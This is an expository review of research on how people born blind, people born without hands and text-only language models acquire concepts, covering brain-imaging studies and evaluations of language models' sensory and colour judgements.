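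A rainbow is not completely abstract to blind people, though. Further out on the side of the same lobe, activity in both groups was higher for "freedom" than for words like "rainbow" or "moon". Other people can point to a rainbow but not to freedom, and blind people's brain activity reflects this difference even though they can't perceive the rainbow.

In a 2020 study by Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and their colleagues, blind and sighted people judged the colours of objects. As Hauptman, Elli and colleagues describe the study, both groups used similar networks for word meaning, but sighted people also used visual areas at the back of the brain. Wang's team found that the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, where "rainbow" had stood out, supported knowledge of object colour in both groups. Ostarek and Bottini review another finding, that information about how similar colours are to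 one another appeared in the visual cortex of sighted people but in temporal areas involved in language in blind people.

### One code or two?

Bi drew on these results in 2021 to propose that the brain stores knowledge in two codes. One comes from the senses and depends on sensory areas. The other comes from language and reasoning, and depends on the upper anterior temporal lobe and the language network. A sighted person knows in both codes that lemons are yellow, while a person born blind knows it only in the second, so both people can give the same answer.

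The proposal accounts for several behavioural results. Blind and sighted people make much the same predictions about whether two lemons will match in colour, because knowledge from language is enough for that. Colour affects how people sort fruit only if they are sighted, perhaps because the sensory code brings colour to mind automatically.

It also suggests that the groups should differ most when the things being compared share a colour word. In an experiment that Hauptman, Elli and colleagues mention, areas for perceiving colour became active when sighted people judged whether a school bus is closer in colour to an egg yolk or to butter. All three are yellow, so the word "yellow" doesn't help. Someone with only the language-derived code would have to guess unless they had heard the shades described.

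The results for animals and for verbs that describe light are harder to explain with the proposal. Sparkling is as visual as red, but the sighted participants showed no extra activity in visual areas when they heard "sparkle" or compared two birds. To explain this, Hauptman and her co-authors turn to an older theory that divides a concept into an abstract core and a procedure for recognising examples. On this account, everybody uses the core whenever they understand the word, and sighted people use the visual procedure only when a task calls for it. A driver who has to stop at a flashing light can recognise the flashing without comparing it to a stored picture, because flashing is simple and looks different each time, whereas people have to remember the colour of a particular fruit.

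The authors call this explanation speculative, and it is hard to test with scans. If the sensory code appears only for some visual concepts and in some tasks, failing to find it is weak evidence against the explanation. Interfering with the visual areas would be a better test. If sighted people do have two codes, disrupting their colour areas should make them worse at comparing the colours of school buses and egg yolks, but they should still know that lemons are yellow.

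Two groups can also use the same region for different things. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* tests whether an area towards the back of the brain stores shapes in sighted people but has taken on a more general conceptual role in people blind from early in life. Both groups heard the names of man-made objects and answered questions about each object's shape and other properties. As the title indicates, the area held similar information about shape in both groups. Blind people can learn shapes by touch but not colours, so this result doesn't show how they store colours.

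The evidence for two codes is good for the colours of objects but poor for animals and verbs of light. It shows only that the second code doesn't need vision. Calling that code "language-derived" depends partly on ruling out vision, and a blind person might also have worked out some colours by reasoning.

### Seeing hands and tools

The imaging studies of people born without hands described below measured brain responses to pictures, films and the participants' own movements, not to words. They therefore provide less direct evidence about the concept of hammering than the studies of blind people provide about the meaning of "sparkle".

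In people with hands, part of the visual cortex responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools. In *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) tested whether this overlap comes from a lifetime of seeing one's own hands hold tools. They showed five people born without hands pictures of hands, feet, tools and large objects such as tables and refrigerators. Four of the five showed the usual overlap, Vannuscorps told the Harvard Gazette (2017), and he suggested that it may be innate.

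People born blind are the opposite case, since they have held tools but never seen them. In Peelen, Bracci and colleagues' *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops without Vision*, participants heard the names of tools, animals and objects too large to handle, and this region responded selectively to tools even in people born blind. Striem-Amit and colleagues conclude from the two cases together that no specific sensory or motor experience is crucial for how this region is organised.

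That conclusion is reasonable, but Striem-Amit went further in Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), saying that the mechanism might develop without any experience at all. The data don't show this, because both groups had some experience of tools. Holding tools may be enough for a blind child, and watching other people hold them may be enough for a child without hands.

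### Watching someone open a door

*Large-scale organization of the hand action observation network*, by Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues, reports on the same five people, who watched films of actions during the same scanning session. The two findings therefore come from one small group and don't confirm each other as findings from two separate samples would. The team removed two of the nine typical participants in the comparison group for poor performance.

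The films lasted two seconds each and showed an actor opening or closing a door or a bin with a hand or a foot. In some, the actor touched the object without opening or closing it, and participants had to respond to these with a foot. The researchers trained a classifier to tell opening from closing using brain activity recorded during the door films and tested it on activity from the bin films, then did the reverse. A door swings sideways and a lid goes up, so the classifier could succeed only if the brain activity contained information about opening that did not depend on a particular movement.

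The action observation network consists of three regions, one each in the visual cortex, parietal lobe and premotor cortex, that respond more to human actions than to other moving things. Vannuscorps and colleagues found that this network represents hand actions in people born without hands, and that its layout is intact. The network shouldn't represent hand actions in these people if its regions learn to work together because people repeatedly see their own hands move as they move them.

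The participants had opened many doors with their feet, however. The researchers chose hand movements that no foot could copy, such as gripping the edge of a lid between the fingertips, but the purpose was familiar. The participants could have learned to connect the sight of somebody opening a door with their own way of opening one. The researchers claim only that practice with the same body part is unnecessary. The study is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that no practice of any kind is needed.

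Other studies suggest that such connections do exist. In 2007, Valeria Gazzola and her colleagues scanned two people born without hands as they watched hand actions, and found activity in the areas the two used to move their feet and mouths. In 2012, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and her colleagues reported on a woman born without limbs. Her motor areas became active when she watched actions whose goals she could achieve in another way. When she watched actions she couldn't do at all, areas that people use to think about other minds became active too.

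These scans can't easily show whether people simulate a foot movement in order to recognise the hand action or, as Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue, only after recognising it. This is because the scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which take seconds, and recognising an action takes much less time.

A more recent conference abstract, *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, extends the finding to tools. Eighteen typical participants and seven people born without hands watched actors use tools in simple and complex ways, with a hand or a foot. In both groups, the brain responded to each kind of tool use in much the same way whichever body part the actor used.

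### Reaching with a foot

When a person reaches for a ball with a foot, some of the brain's work must be specific to the foot, since the leg has its own muscles and joints. Other work, such as setting the goal, could be the same when reaching with a hand. Researchers call a brain region effector-independent if its activity depends on the type of action and not on the body part that performs it.

Testing for this in people with hands is hard, because someone who has rarely grasped anything with a foot may imagine using a hand instead, and imagining a movement activates many of the same areas as making it. People who have always used their feet have no experience of grasping by hand to draw on. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, therefore scanned four people born without hands or arms as they reached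 with the right foot to touch or grasp an object. Typical participants did the same with the right hand.

In the primary sensorimotor cortex, which controls movement and receives touch most directly, activity depended on which body part the person used. The foot area was more active in people using their feet, and the hand area in people using their hands. In parts of the premotor and parietal cortex, and deeper in the brain, activity differed between touching and grasping, in the same direction for feet and hands. From the back of the upper premotor cortex to the front, activity gradually depended less on the body part and more on the type of action.

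A classifier could also tell touching from grasping by foot in areas that earlier studies had identified with hand actions.

This is impressive consistency for only four people, but the finding is narrower than the phrase "action system" suggests. Every area that distinguished the two actions responded more to reaching than to grasping, although earlier studies of hands had found partly separate networks for the two. Liu and colleagues think no area responded more to grasping because participants couldn't see the object or their own limbs. The experiment shows that feet and hands share a difference in brain response between reaching and grasping, but it doesn't show that they share a separate system for each action.

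Reaching for things is older than our species, so evolution might have built a general system for it. Using scissors is far more recent. Martinez-Addiego, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-type mapping principles extend beyond evolutionarily conserved actions*, scanned typical participants using tools with their hands and with their feet, and also included people born without hands. Again, primary sensorimotor areas reflected the body part in both groups, while higher areas of the tool-use network reflected the type of action, whichever limb performed it.

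One participant was Alvin Law, a 65-year-old born without arms because his mother had taken thalidomide. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities*, he learned as a young child to do everyday tasks with his feet. Liu told the same outlet that the primary motor cortex had not reorganised for using tools with the feet, even in people who had used them that way all their lives.

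These higher areas could plausibly store knowledge about cutting that Law shares with people who have hands. That would fit a weak embodied theory, because the knowledge would be in the motor system but not specific to the hand. But the participants were performing actions, and an area that helps someone cut paper may have no part in understanding the verb "cut".

### Where the brain does change

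Typical organisation has limits, which are clearest in the brain areas most directly connected to the muscles and skin. When people with two hands move the fingers of one hand, an orderly pattern of activity also appears in the cortical area for the other hand. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* reports that in people born with one hand, this pattern is weaker in the area for the missing hand, even when they perform the task as well as other people.

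Using a body part can also make the brain's map of it more orderly. The cortex that receives touch typically doesn't have an orderly map with a separate area for each toe. Dempsey-Jones, Wesselink and colleagues (2019), in *Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users*, found such maps in two artists born without upper limbs who paint with their feet. The maps resembled the usual map of the fingers.

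Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2018), in *Plasticity based on compensatory effector use*, found that relying on the feet changes the association cortex, which combines and further processes information, but not the primary sensorimotor cortex. This can be reconciled with the toe maps if practice can refine the foot's area without expanding it into the missing hand's area.

### Why the layout is so often typical

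Researchers explain the similarities in different ways, and the explanations make different predictions.

One explanation is that genes determine in advance roughly what each region will process. This explains why the area for hands and tools can appear in people who have never had hands, but it accounts less well for cultural inventions. As Vannuscorps and colleagues point out, part of the visual cortex specialises in letters only in people who have learned to read. Writing is too recent for evolution to have set aside a region for it. Tool use by foot is similarly hard to explain with a very specific innate plan, though not with a general one that separates the goal of an action from the limb used.

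Another explanation is that a region's role depends on its connections. The area for hands and tools is connected to regions that guide action, and blind people and people born without hands have those regions too. A region could then do its usual job even when its usual input is missing. This overlaps with the genetic explanation, because genes may lay down the connections. The two explanations differ if experience has to tune the connections afterwards, and Vannuscorps and colleagues present whether it does as the open question.

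It is also possible that both groups learn much the same things as other people, but in a different way. *Tool Knowledge Independent of Visual Experience* (Mahon, 2010) reports parietal responses specific to tools in blind people and attributes them to movement and touch. Bedny and colleagues favour a similar explanation for verbs. They doubt that conceptual regions are less able to change than sensory ones. They think blind children still get the experience that matters for verbs, because people talk to them and they live among other people. If so, children who grow up with normal sight but very little language should show larger changes in conceptual regions than blind children do.

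In Medical Xpress, Striem-Amit suggested a way to test whether watching others use tools helps shape the brain area for hands and tools. Her team had not yet carried out the test in 2017. The spouses and children of people born without hands use their own hands, but have for years watched a family member use tools with their feet. If pictures of feet activate this area more in them than in other people, watching must have helped shape it.

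## How far language models trained on text alone match human concepts

People born blind can still touch, taste and hear, but a language model trained only on text can do none of these. Its answers about lemons or hammering come entirely from what people have written, so if those answers match people's, writing must contain enough information to produce the match.

A poor match is harder to interpret, because a better program might get more out of the same text. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a model's performance as a lower bound on what language conveys about the senses. A good match is also weak evidence of what one person could learn from language. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites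 an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

### Which models count as text-only

Older programs are the clearest cases of language models trained on text alone. Researchers published how they built GloVe, word2vec and BERT, and all three learned from text. The same is true of some later models that anyone can download, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.

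Outsiders rely on companies to disclose what their commercial models were trained on. Xu and colleagues count OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 as text-only, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images. Some studies that gave GPT-4 only written questions treated it as a language model, but Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues warn in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) that its training may have included images. Most of today's leading systems are also trained on images, so much of the evidence about text-only learning comes from older or smaller models.

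Even GPT-3.5 did not learn strictly from text alone. After its main training, OpenAI adjusted it using judgments of its answers by people who could draw on what they had seen and touched. Xu and colleagues doubt that this changed much, because the method penalises large departures from the original model, but they can't check.

### Three ways to measure a model's concepts

In the first method, researchers compare the vectors for every pair of words and correlate the similarities with people's ratings, as in the studies of animals and verbs. A modern model computes a different vector for a word in each sentence, so researchers often average a word's vectors over many sentences.

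The second method is to ask the model for ratings, giving it much the same instructions as people get. The third method is to fit a formula that predicts human judgements from the vectors, then test it on words not used in the fitting.

The methods can give different results. When Bao and Hasson pruned GloVe's vectors using all but one of the verbs of touching, the correlation for the left-out verb rose from 0.16 to 0.40 for blind people's ratings and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sighted people's. The vectors contained some information about touch, but irrelevant numbers had obscured it. Fitting a formula can also overstate what a model has learned, if the human data used in the fitting supply information that the model lacks.

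### Colour terms and colour space

Both problems affect an early study of colour, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). The study took vectors for colour terms from three text-only models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and compared them with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. CIELAB's three dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow.

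For 18 common colour terms, the team ranked the pairs by similarity, once by the vectors and once by CIELAB. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons

A comparison might be whether red is closer to orange than to blue. When the researchers put the colour words into simple sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. If there were no ties, its vectors agreed with CIELAB on 62 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The match was well short of the near-perfect ring that some people born blind produce, but it was better than chance and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A simpler set of word embeddings, fastText, scored 0.23.

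Abdou and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a colour patch's position in CIELAB from the vectors of its names. For BERT, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled colours. Much of this gain probably came from the people who named the patches. In an earlier study, 51 people had named each patch, and the team averaged the vectors of those names. If 40 people call a patch "blue" and 11 call it "turquoise", its vector is mostly the one for "blue". Patches that look alike get similar names and therefore similar vectors, whatever the model has learned about colour. Simple counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points.

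### Six kinds of sensation

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are. The prompts included three example pairs with human ratings, and the team averaged ten answers for each new pair. The table shows the highest correlation with human judgements.

| What the model compared | Best model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
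| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

A map of GPT-4's colour similarity ratings formed the familiar colour wheel. GPT-4 also rated tones an octave apart as more alike than some tones that are closer in pitch, as Western listeners do.

The colours, however, were given as hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should show. FF0000 means 255 units of red and no green or blue, while A020F0 means 160 of red, 32 of green and 240 of blue. A blind person who knew the system could work out roughly how similar the two colours are. Pitch and loudness are also measured in numbers, as hertz and decibels, and GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings using ratios and octaves. The correlations were much lower for tastes and instruments, which have names such as "quinine"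 and "clarinet" but no such scale. So the highest scores may come more from arithmetic and textbook knowledge than from an idea of how things look or sound.

The low score for consonants is better than it seems, because people also disagree about them. When the researchers split the human raters in half, the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46.

### From pleasantness to the use of the torso

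Similarity judgements don't show which parts of a concept a model has got right. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately using norms, which are large published sets of people's ratings of words on many scales. The Glasgow Norms include valence (how good or bad something is), emotional arousal, size and how easily a word brings an image to mind. In the Lancaster Norms, people rate how much they experience something through each of six senses, including sensation of their own body, and through actions of five body parts.

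The team had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini rate about 4,400 words, in four rounds each. At first, the OpenAI models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the team changed the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The models' ratings mostly agreed well with people's on the Glasgow scales. GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.71 for concreteness. Agreement was lower for the senses and body parts. The researchers also turned each set of scales into distances between words and compared these with the distances for individual people. For the two OpenAI models combined, the correlation was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and another 0.20 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

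People differ in their ratings too, so Xu and colleagues also compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. They expressed the gap in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The table averages their figures over the scales of each kind. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Glasgow scales | Senses | Movement |
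|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.08 |
| PaLM 2 (text) | 0.76 | 3.88 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | −0.56 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 0.08 | 3.85 | 1.91 |

These figures support the main finding that text-only models do worse on the senses and movement than on other features, but not the further claim that movement is the hardest. In all four models, the gap for movement is no larger than the gap for the senses. People may agree less, or less evenly, when they rate movement, and either would make the gap look smaller. In that case, disagreement among people may also explain part of the low correlation for movement.

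GPT-4's ratings of how much things involve the hands and arms agreed with individual people's ratings better than two people's ratings agreed with each other. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that gives typical answers avoids individual quirks. If any two raters correlate at 0.5, each should correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.5, or about 0.71. GPT-4 could therefore agree with individuals better than another person does, yet still differ considerably from the average human rating.

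Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why models trained on text alone have trouble with movement. The first is that people may seldom write about which body parts they use. Few people have reason to write that picking a flower takes a hand, just as they rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The second is that knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Only the second explanation would support an embodied theory.

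### Could the models have copied the ratings?

The norms are public, so the ratings may have been in a model's training data. A match would then show only that the model had memorised them. Psychologists who use models this way call this problem contamination.

Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4's ratings with other norms for the same or related features, and GPT-4 still did well. For example, its valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.93 in the first comparison. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one questionnaire, but it does little to rule out that GPT-4 copied published ratings, because the researchers chose the other norms partly for being publicly available and widely used.

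The uneven results are better evidence. The Lancaster Norms, which list nearly 40,000 words, are also public, so a model that had simply memorised published ratings should have done well on the senses and movement. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did not do well on these. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because it could have memorised the ratings.

Marjieh and colleagues collected new human ratings for two of their six tests, pitch and consonants, so the models could not have trained on them. On both tests, GPT-4's ratings matched people's about as closely as the ratings from two halves of the human group matched each other. Copying human ratings from the training data therefore can't fully explain the match, at least for sounds.

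*Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) discusses fine-tuning, a further round of training, as an alternative that takes fewer resources than giving models more senses. Earlier researchers had a model estimate the age at which people learn a word, then adjusted the model to bring its estimates closer to the human figures. Its estimates improved substantially after training on 2,000 such ratings. A model trained this way on sensory ratings might match people's answers without learning anything else about smells or hands.

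### Does training on images help?

In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, especially on scales related to vision. The team calculated how strongly each scale correlates with the visual scale in human ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easily a word brings an image to mind but only 0.01 for taste. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

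Training on images may not explain why the newer models match people better, because they differ from the older ones in many other ways. Gemini had trained on images but was further from people on the visual scale than GPT-3.5, with gaps of 1.79 and 1.44 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performs about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as support for their general conclusion, but it suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about the same for colour, pitch, taste and consonants, and they attribute that advantage to better training on text.

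A fairer comparison uses pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they have had visual training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models, including several language models and versions of them that the same company or other developers had extended to handle images. The models answered 1,400 written questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent.

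| Language model | Text only | With visual training |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. All four differences were positive, so there may be a small real benefit. But the largest text-only model beat the smaller models with vision by more than 10 points.

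People answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent correctly. The model had helped draft the questions, which may have given it an advantage. It dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

In a second task, the team took 349 sets of three sensory adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checked whether the vector for "small" was closer to the one for "little" than to the one for "big". Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. BERT did best overall, with 72 per cent, while its visual counterpart got 64. But CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, got 75 per cent on visual words, more than any other model listed for this task.

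The comparison with CLIP suggests that the timing of visual training may matter. The models in the table had learned most of what they knew about words before they received any images, so later training may have taught them to describe pictures without changing how they answer questions about sensory properties. Sighted children see things while they are learning the words for them. The results therefore show that this kind of visual training adds little to the models' answers about sensory properties, but they are weak evidence that learning words and sights together would also add little.

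### Pink parties

Colour metaphors are a different kind of test because people often can't look up the answers. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues compared language models with people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people and painters. They asked participants to choose colours for words like "physics" and, ScienceBlog reports, to explain phrases such as "on red alert" and "it was a very pink party". According to Stanford University (2025), the team recruited more than 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colour-blind men, and put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

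The colour-blind and other participants chose very similar colours. GPT was consistent across runs, but its choices differed considerably from those of both groups, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*. It also often gave incoherent answers when the researchers asked it to invert its own associations. The painters seem to have understood metaphors better, which ScienceBlog links to their direct experience of colour.

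Guilbeault told AIhub's *Statistical or embodied* (2026) that the comparison was meant to show how far a statistical approach can get and what it misses. But the groups differ in more than their experience of colour. Painters also read and talk about colour a lot, and GPT-3.5 is an early model that may have struggled with unusual metaphors of any kind. People born blind would have been a more useful comparison group than colour-blind people, who still see many colours. If people born blind had chosen the same colours as sighted people, never having seen colour could not by itself explain GPT's odd choices.

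A later model does better on a related task. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could estimate how strongly people associate words with 71 colours. As the title indicates, it could estimate even fine differences. But GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so this doesn't show that text is enough.

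### Words defined by other words

A model could reproduce all of people's similarity judgements without representing what any of the words refer to. For example, rotating the colour ring would match each word to a different colour but leave every similarity unchanged. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* explains the general objection that a text-only model represents each word by the words it appears with, and represents those words in the same way. Such a model can't understand any words if understanding one requires simulating an experience, as the strong embodied theory claims, but the studies of blind people count against that theory.

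Another reply is that models can connect words to specifications of things in the world. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colour patches and had it name each from a list of 15 colour names. They scored how closely its groupings matched those of 103 English speakers, with 1 meaning identical groupings and 0 meaning no more overlap than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59, while English speakers in an earlier laboratory study scored about 0.73. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 divided the blues into lighter and darker regions as Russian speakers do.

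The index alone can't answer the objection about reference, because it compares only which patches are grouped together. GPT-4 would get the same score if it swapped the words "red" and "green" throughout. GPT-4's use of the Russian words is better evidence, because it seems to apply them to the right colours. A hex code also makes a screen produce a particular light, much as Mary could pick out red things with an instrument before she had seen red. Still, the model links one string of symbols to another, and someone has to look at a screen to establish that the result is blue.

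Chen and colleagues' experiment also depends on human sight, because GPT-4 received only the tags that photographers had attached to their pictures. A photograph of a crab, for example, had tags such as "aquarium" and "saltwater", with the category name removed. Given 86 categories, the model chose the correct one 70 per cent of the time. A version that received the pictures themselves got 90 per cent right, although it had no worked examples and the text version had three for each category. When the researchers replaced the category names with made-up words, the text version's score fell to 37 per cent, so it must have been using what it had learned about the categories in training.

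Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, compare text-only models with Mary. They showed six models 50 examples of two groups of phrases and had them assign new phrases to one group or the other. The groups differed in how the phrases look or sound, for example in whether the words rhyme or whether one letter is a capital. Most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best averaged 60 per cent.

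Lee and Lim conclude that models need sensory experience to learn how words are spelled and sound. A better explanation may be that language models receive text in chunks, often whole words, rather than letter by letter. A lack of sight can't explain the models' failures, because a blind person who reads braille could do these tasks by touch and hearing. GPT-4 initially scored over 80 per cent. Lee and Lim could not repeat this result a few weeks later, but the newer GPT-4o did similarly well.

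### Do models fail where blind people fail?

Blind people know the colours of animals less well than their shapes, and simple word vectors also captured shape better than colour. Yang and colleagues draw the same parallel between models and blind people, but their results fit it poorly. The visual questions on which models did worst were mostly about shape, direction and position, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after it has turned 45 degrees. Blind people can learn shapes by touch, for example by tracing a 7 with a finger.

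Blind people seem to do better than text-only models on sensory ratings. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, 17 Dutch people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people rated 100 nouns on six senses, much as in the Lancaster Norms. The instructions asked how much "people" experience each thing by seeing, hearing and so on, so participants could answer for others, as the models did. The two groups' ratings for vision did not differ, but the blind participants gave higher ratings for touch to everything except animals, which people seldom handle.

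The comparison with text-only models is indirect. The Dutch study compared average ratings of 100 nouns, while Xu and colleagues compared how closely ratings of thousands of English words correlate. Still, GPT-3.5's visual ratings were clearly less similar to people's ratings than two people's ratings are to each other, and the blind group showed no sign of a similar gap. Wording can also affect the results. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that when other researchers asked deaf people how much "you" can experience things by hearing, they gave lower ratings for sound than hearing people did.

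A few studies have tested models and blind people on the same items. Van Paridon and colleagues used colours and adjectives, and Bao and Hasson used verbs. GPT-4 has also estimated how colourful objects are, and its estimates were mostly closer to people's on average than for individual objects.

In *Embodied language of emotions*, blind and sighted Italians rated how strongly they associate each emotion with different parts of the body. The researchers then calculated the same associations from the vectors of an Italian model trained only on text. The model's estimates correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people born blind and at 0.29 with those of sighted people. Correlations among the four groups of people were much higher, all above 0.79.

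Blind people may rely a little more on language here, as the researchers suggest, but growing up without sight doesn't explain why their answers are slightly closer to the model's. People who lost their sight later in life (0.37) and people with impaired vision (0.40) were just as close to the model as those born blind. People in all three groups have also felt fear in their chests.

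## How the cases differ, and what all the people studied share

People born blind, people born without hands and text-only language models each lack something different that most people use to learn concepts. The table shows what each still has and how they could get the missing knowledge.

| Learner | What is missing | What remains | How the missing knowledge could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person born blind | Sight, and with it any direct experience of colour | Touch, hearing, taste and smell; hands; people to talk to | For colours, mostly through language and reasoning; for shapes, also through touch |
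| Person born without hands | Moving and feeling with hands | Sight and the other senses; feet and mouth; people to talk to | Watching other people's hands, and doing many of the same things with the feet |
| Text-only language model | Every sense, a body and its needs | More text than anyone could read | Text alone |

People born without hands have watched others use their hands since childhood and do many of the same things with their feet, so their results show little about what anyone could learn from words.

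A blind woman's knowledge that orange lies between red and yellow is a much better test of what language can teach, and in this respect she resembles a text-only model. But she learned most of her words in circumstances unlike any model's training. She could be holding a boot when her mother said "boot", and she could ask when she didn't understand something.

### An argument in five premises

If people can do without sight or hands, perhaps very different learners can also arrive at human concepts. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, treats what people know without sensory experience as evidence about whether language models can understand language. The full argument for convergence needs five premises:

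1. Some people have never had a kind of experience that others use in forming a certain concept.
2. They have much the same concept anyway.
3. They replaced the missing experience with something else.
4. If people can replace each kind of experience, a learner could do without all of them at once.
5. The learner doesn't need the other things these people share, such as a human brain and a human upbringing.

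The conclusion is that a learner with a very different body, or with nothing but language, can arrive at human concepts.

Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, considers humans and language models separately. He cites Thomas Aquinas's maxim that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses. If the maxim is right, he adds, thinking requires senses, "at least in humans". If it is wrong about humans, it could still be right about language models, because people might manage without a sense thanks to something that only people have.

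### How much is missing, and how much is the same

Colour is the safest example of an experience that people born blind lack. For other visual words, Ostarek and Bottini suggest that blind people can draw on related sensations from their remaining senses. Things that glimmer are usually smooth and sharp, and staring takes muscular effort, so a blind person can know something of both glimmering and staring first-hand.

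People born without hands may also be missing less information about actions than it seems. Ostarek and Bottini cite an analysis of many imaging studies, which found that thinking about actions regularly activated brain areas in and around those that process visible motion, but not motor areas. They take this to suggest that even people with hands know actions mainly by sight. That is doubtful, because a nearby region also responds to verbs in people born blind. But if it is true, people born without hands still have the more important source of knowledge about actions, which is sight.

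How similar blind and sighted people's concepts are depends on the test. The two groups agree closely on how glowing differs from twinkling, less on which animals look alike, and hardly at all on which animals share a colour. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, found a similar pattern when they gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to mime each of 60 words. The blind participants were as likely as the sighted ones to produce a gesture for things people handle, such as a spoon, but less likely to produce one for animals or for things like bridges.

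Miming is a hard test for someone who has never seen a mime, because a blind person may know what a bridge is and still not know how to show it to a viewer. When the same participants listed features in words, their answers differed mainly in the details. The second premise therefore holds for many concepts if "much the same" allows for differences like these.

### Touch in place of sight

If blind people replace sight with touch, touch should be more prominent in their concepts. *Chinese Children with Congenital and Acquired Blindness Represent Concrete Concepts* reports that spatial relationships affected how blind schoolchildren responded to words for concrete things, and suggests that the children had learned these relationships by touch. They could also have learned some of them from conversation, since people often mention that one thing is above or below another.

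*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* tests the idea more directly. In the Dutch ratings of 100 nouns on a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group averaged 3.35 for touch and the sighted group 2.74. The difference appeared even for things known mainly by their smell, such as petrol and lavender, but not for animals. Only two of the 20 animals were common pets, so few participants would have touched the rest.

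Higher ratings for one sense don't always mean that it compensates for another. In a similar study, deaf people gave higher ratings than hearing people for every sense except hearing. Smell provides little information about sounds, so the deaf participants may have rated their other senses highly just because hearing gave them so little. This explanation fits the blind participants less well, because their ratings were higher overall only for touch. Touch is also the sense best able to make up for missing sight. Across some 24,000 Dutch words, ratings for sight and touch correlate at 0.56, so people can often feel the things they can see.

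Another possible explanation involves language. An analysis of English text found that words for visual properties and words for tactile ones tend to occur in similar contexts. A blind person who learned from such patterns might connect a thing with touch because people talk about how it looks.

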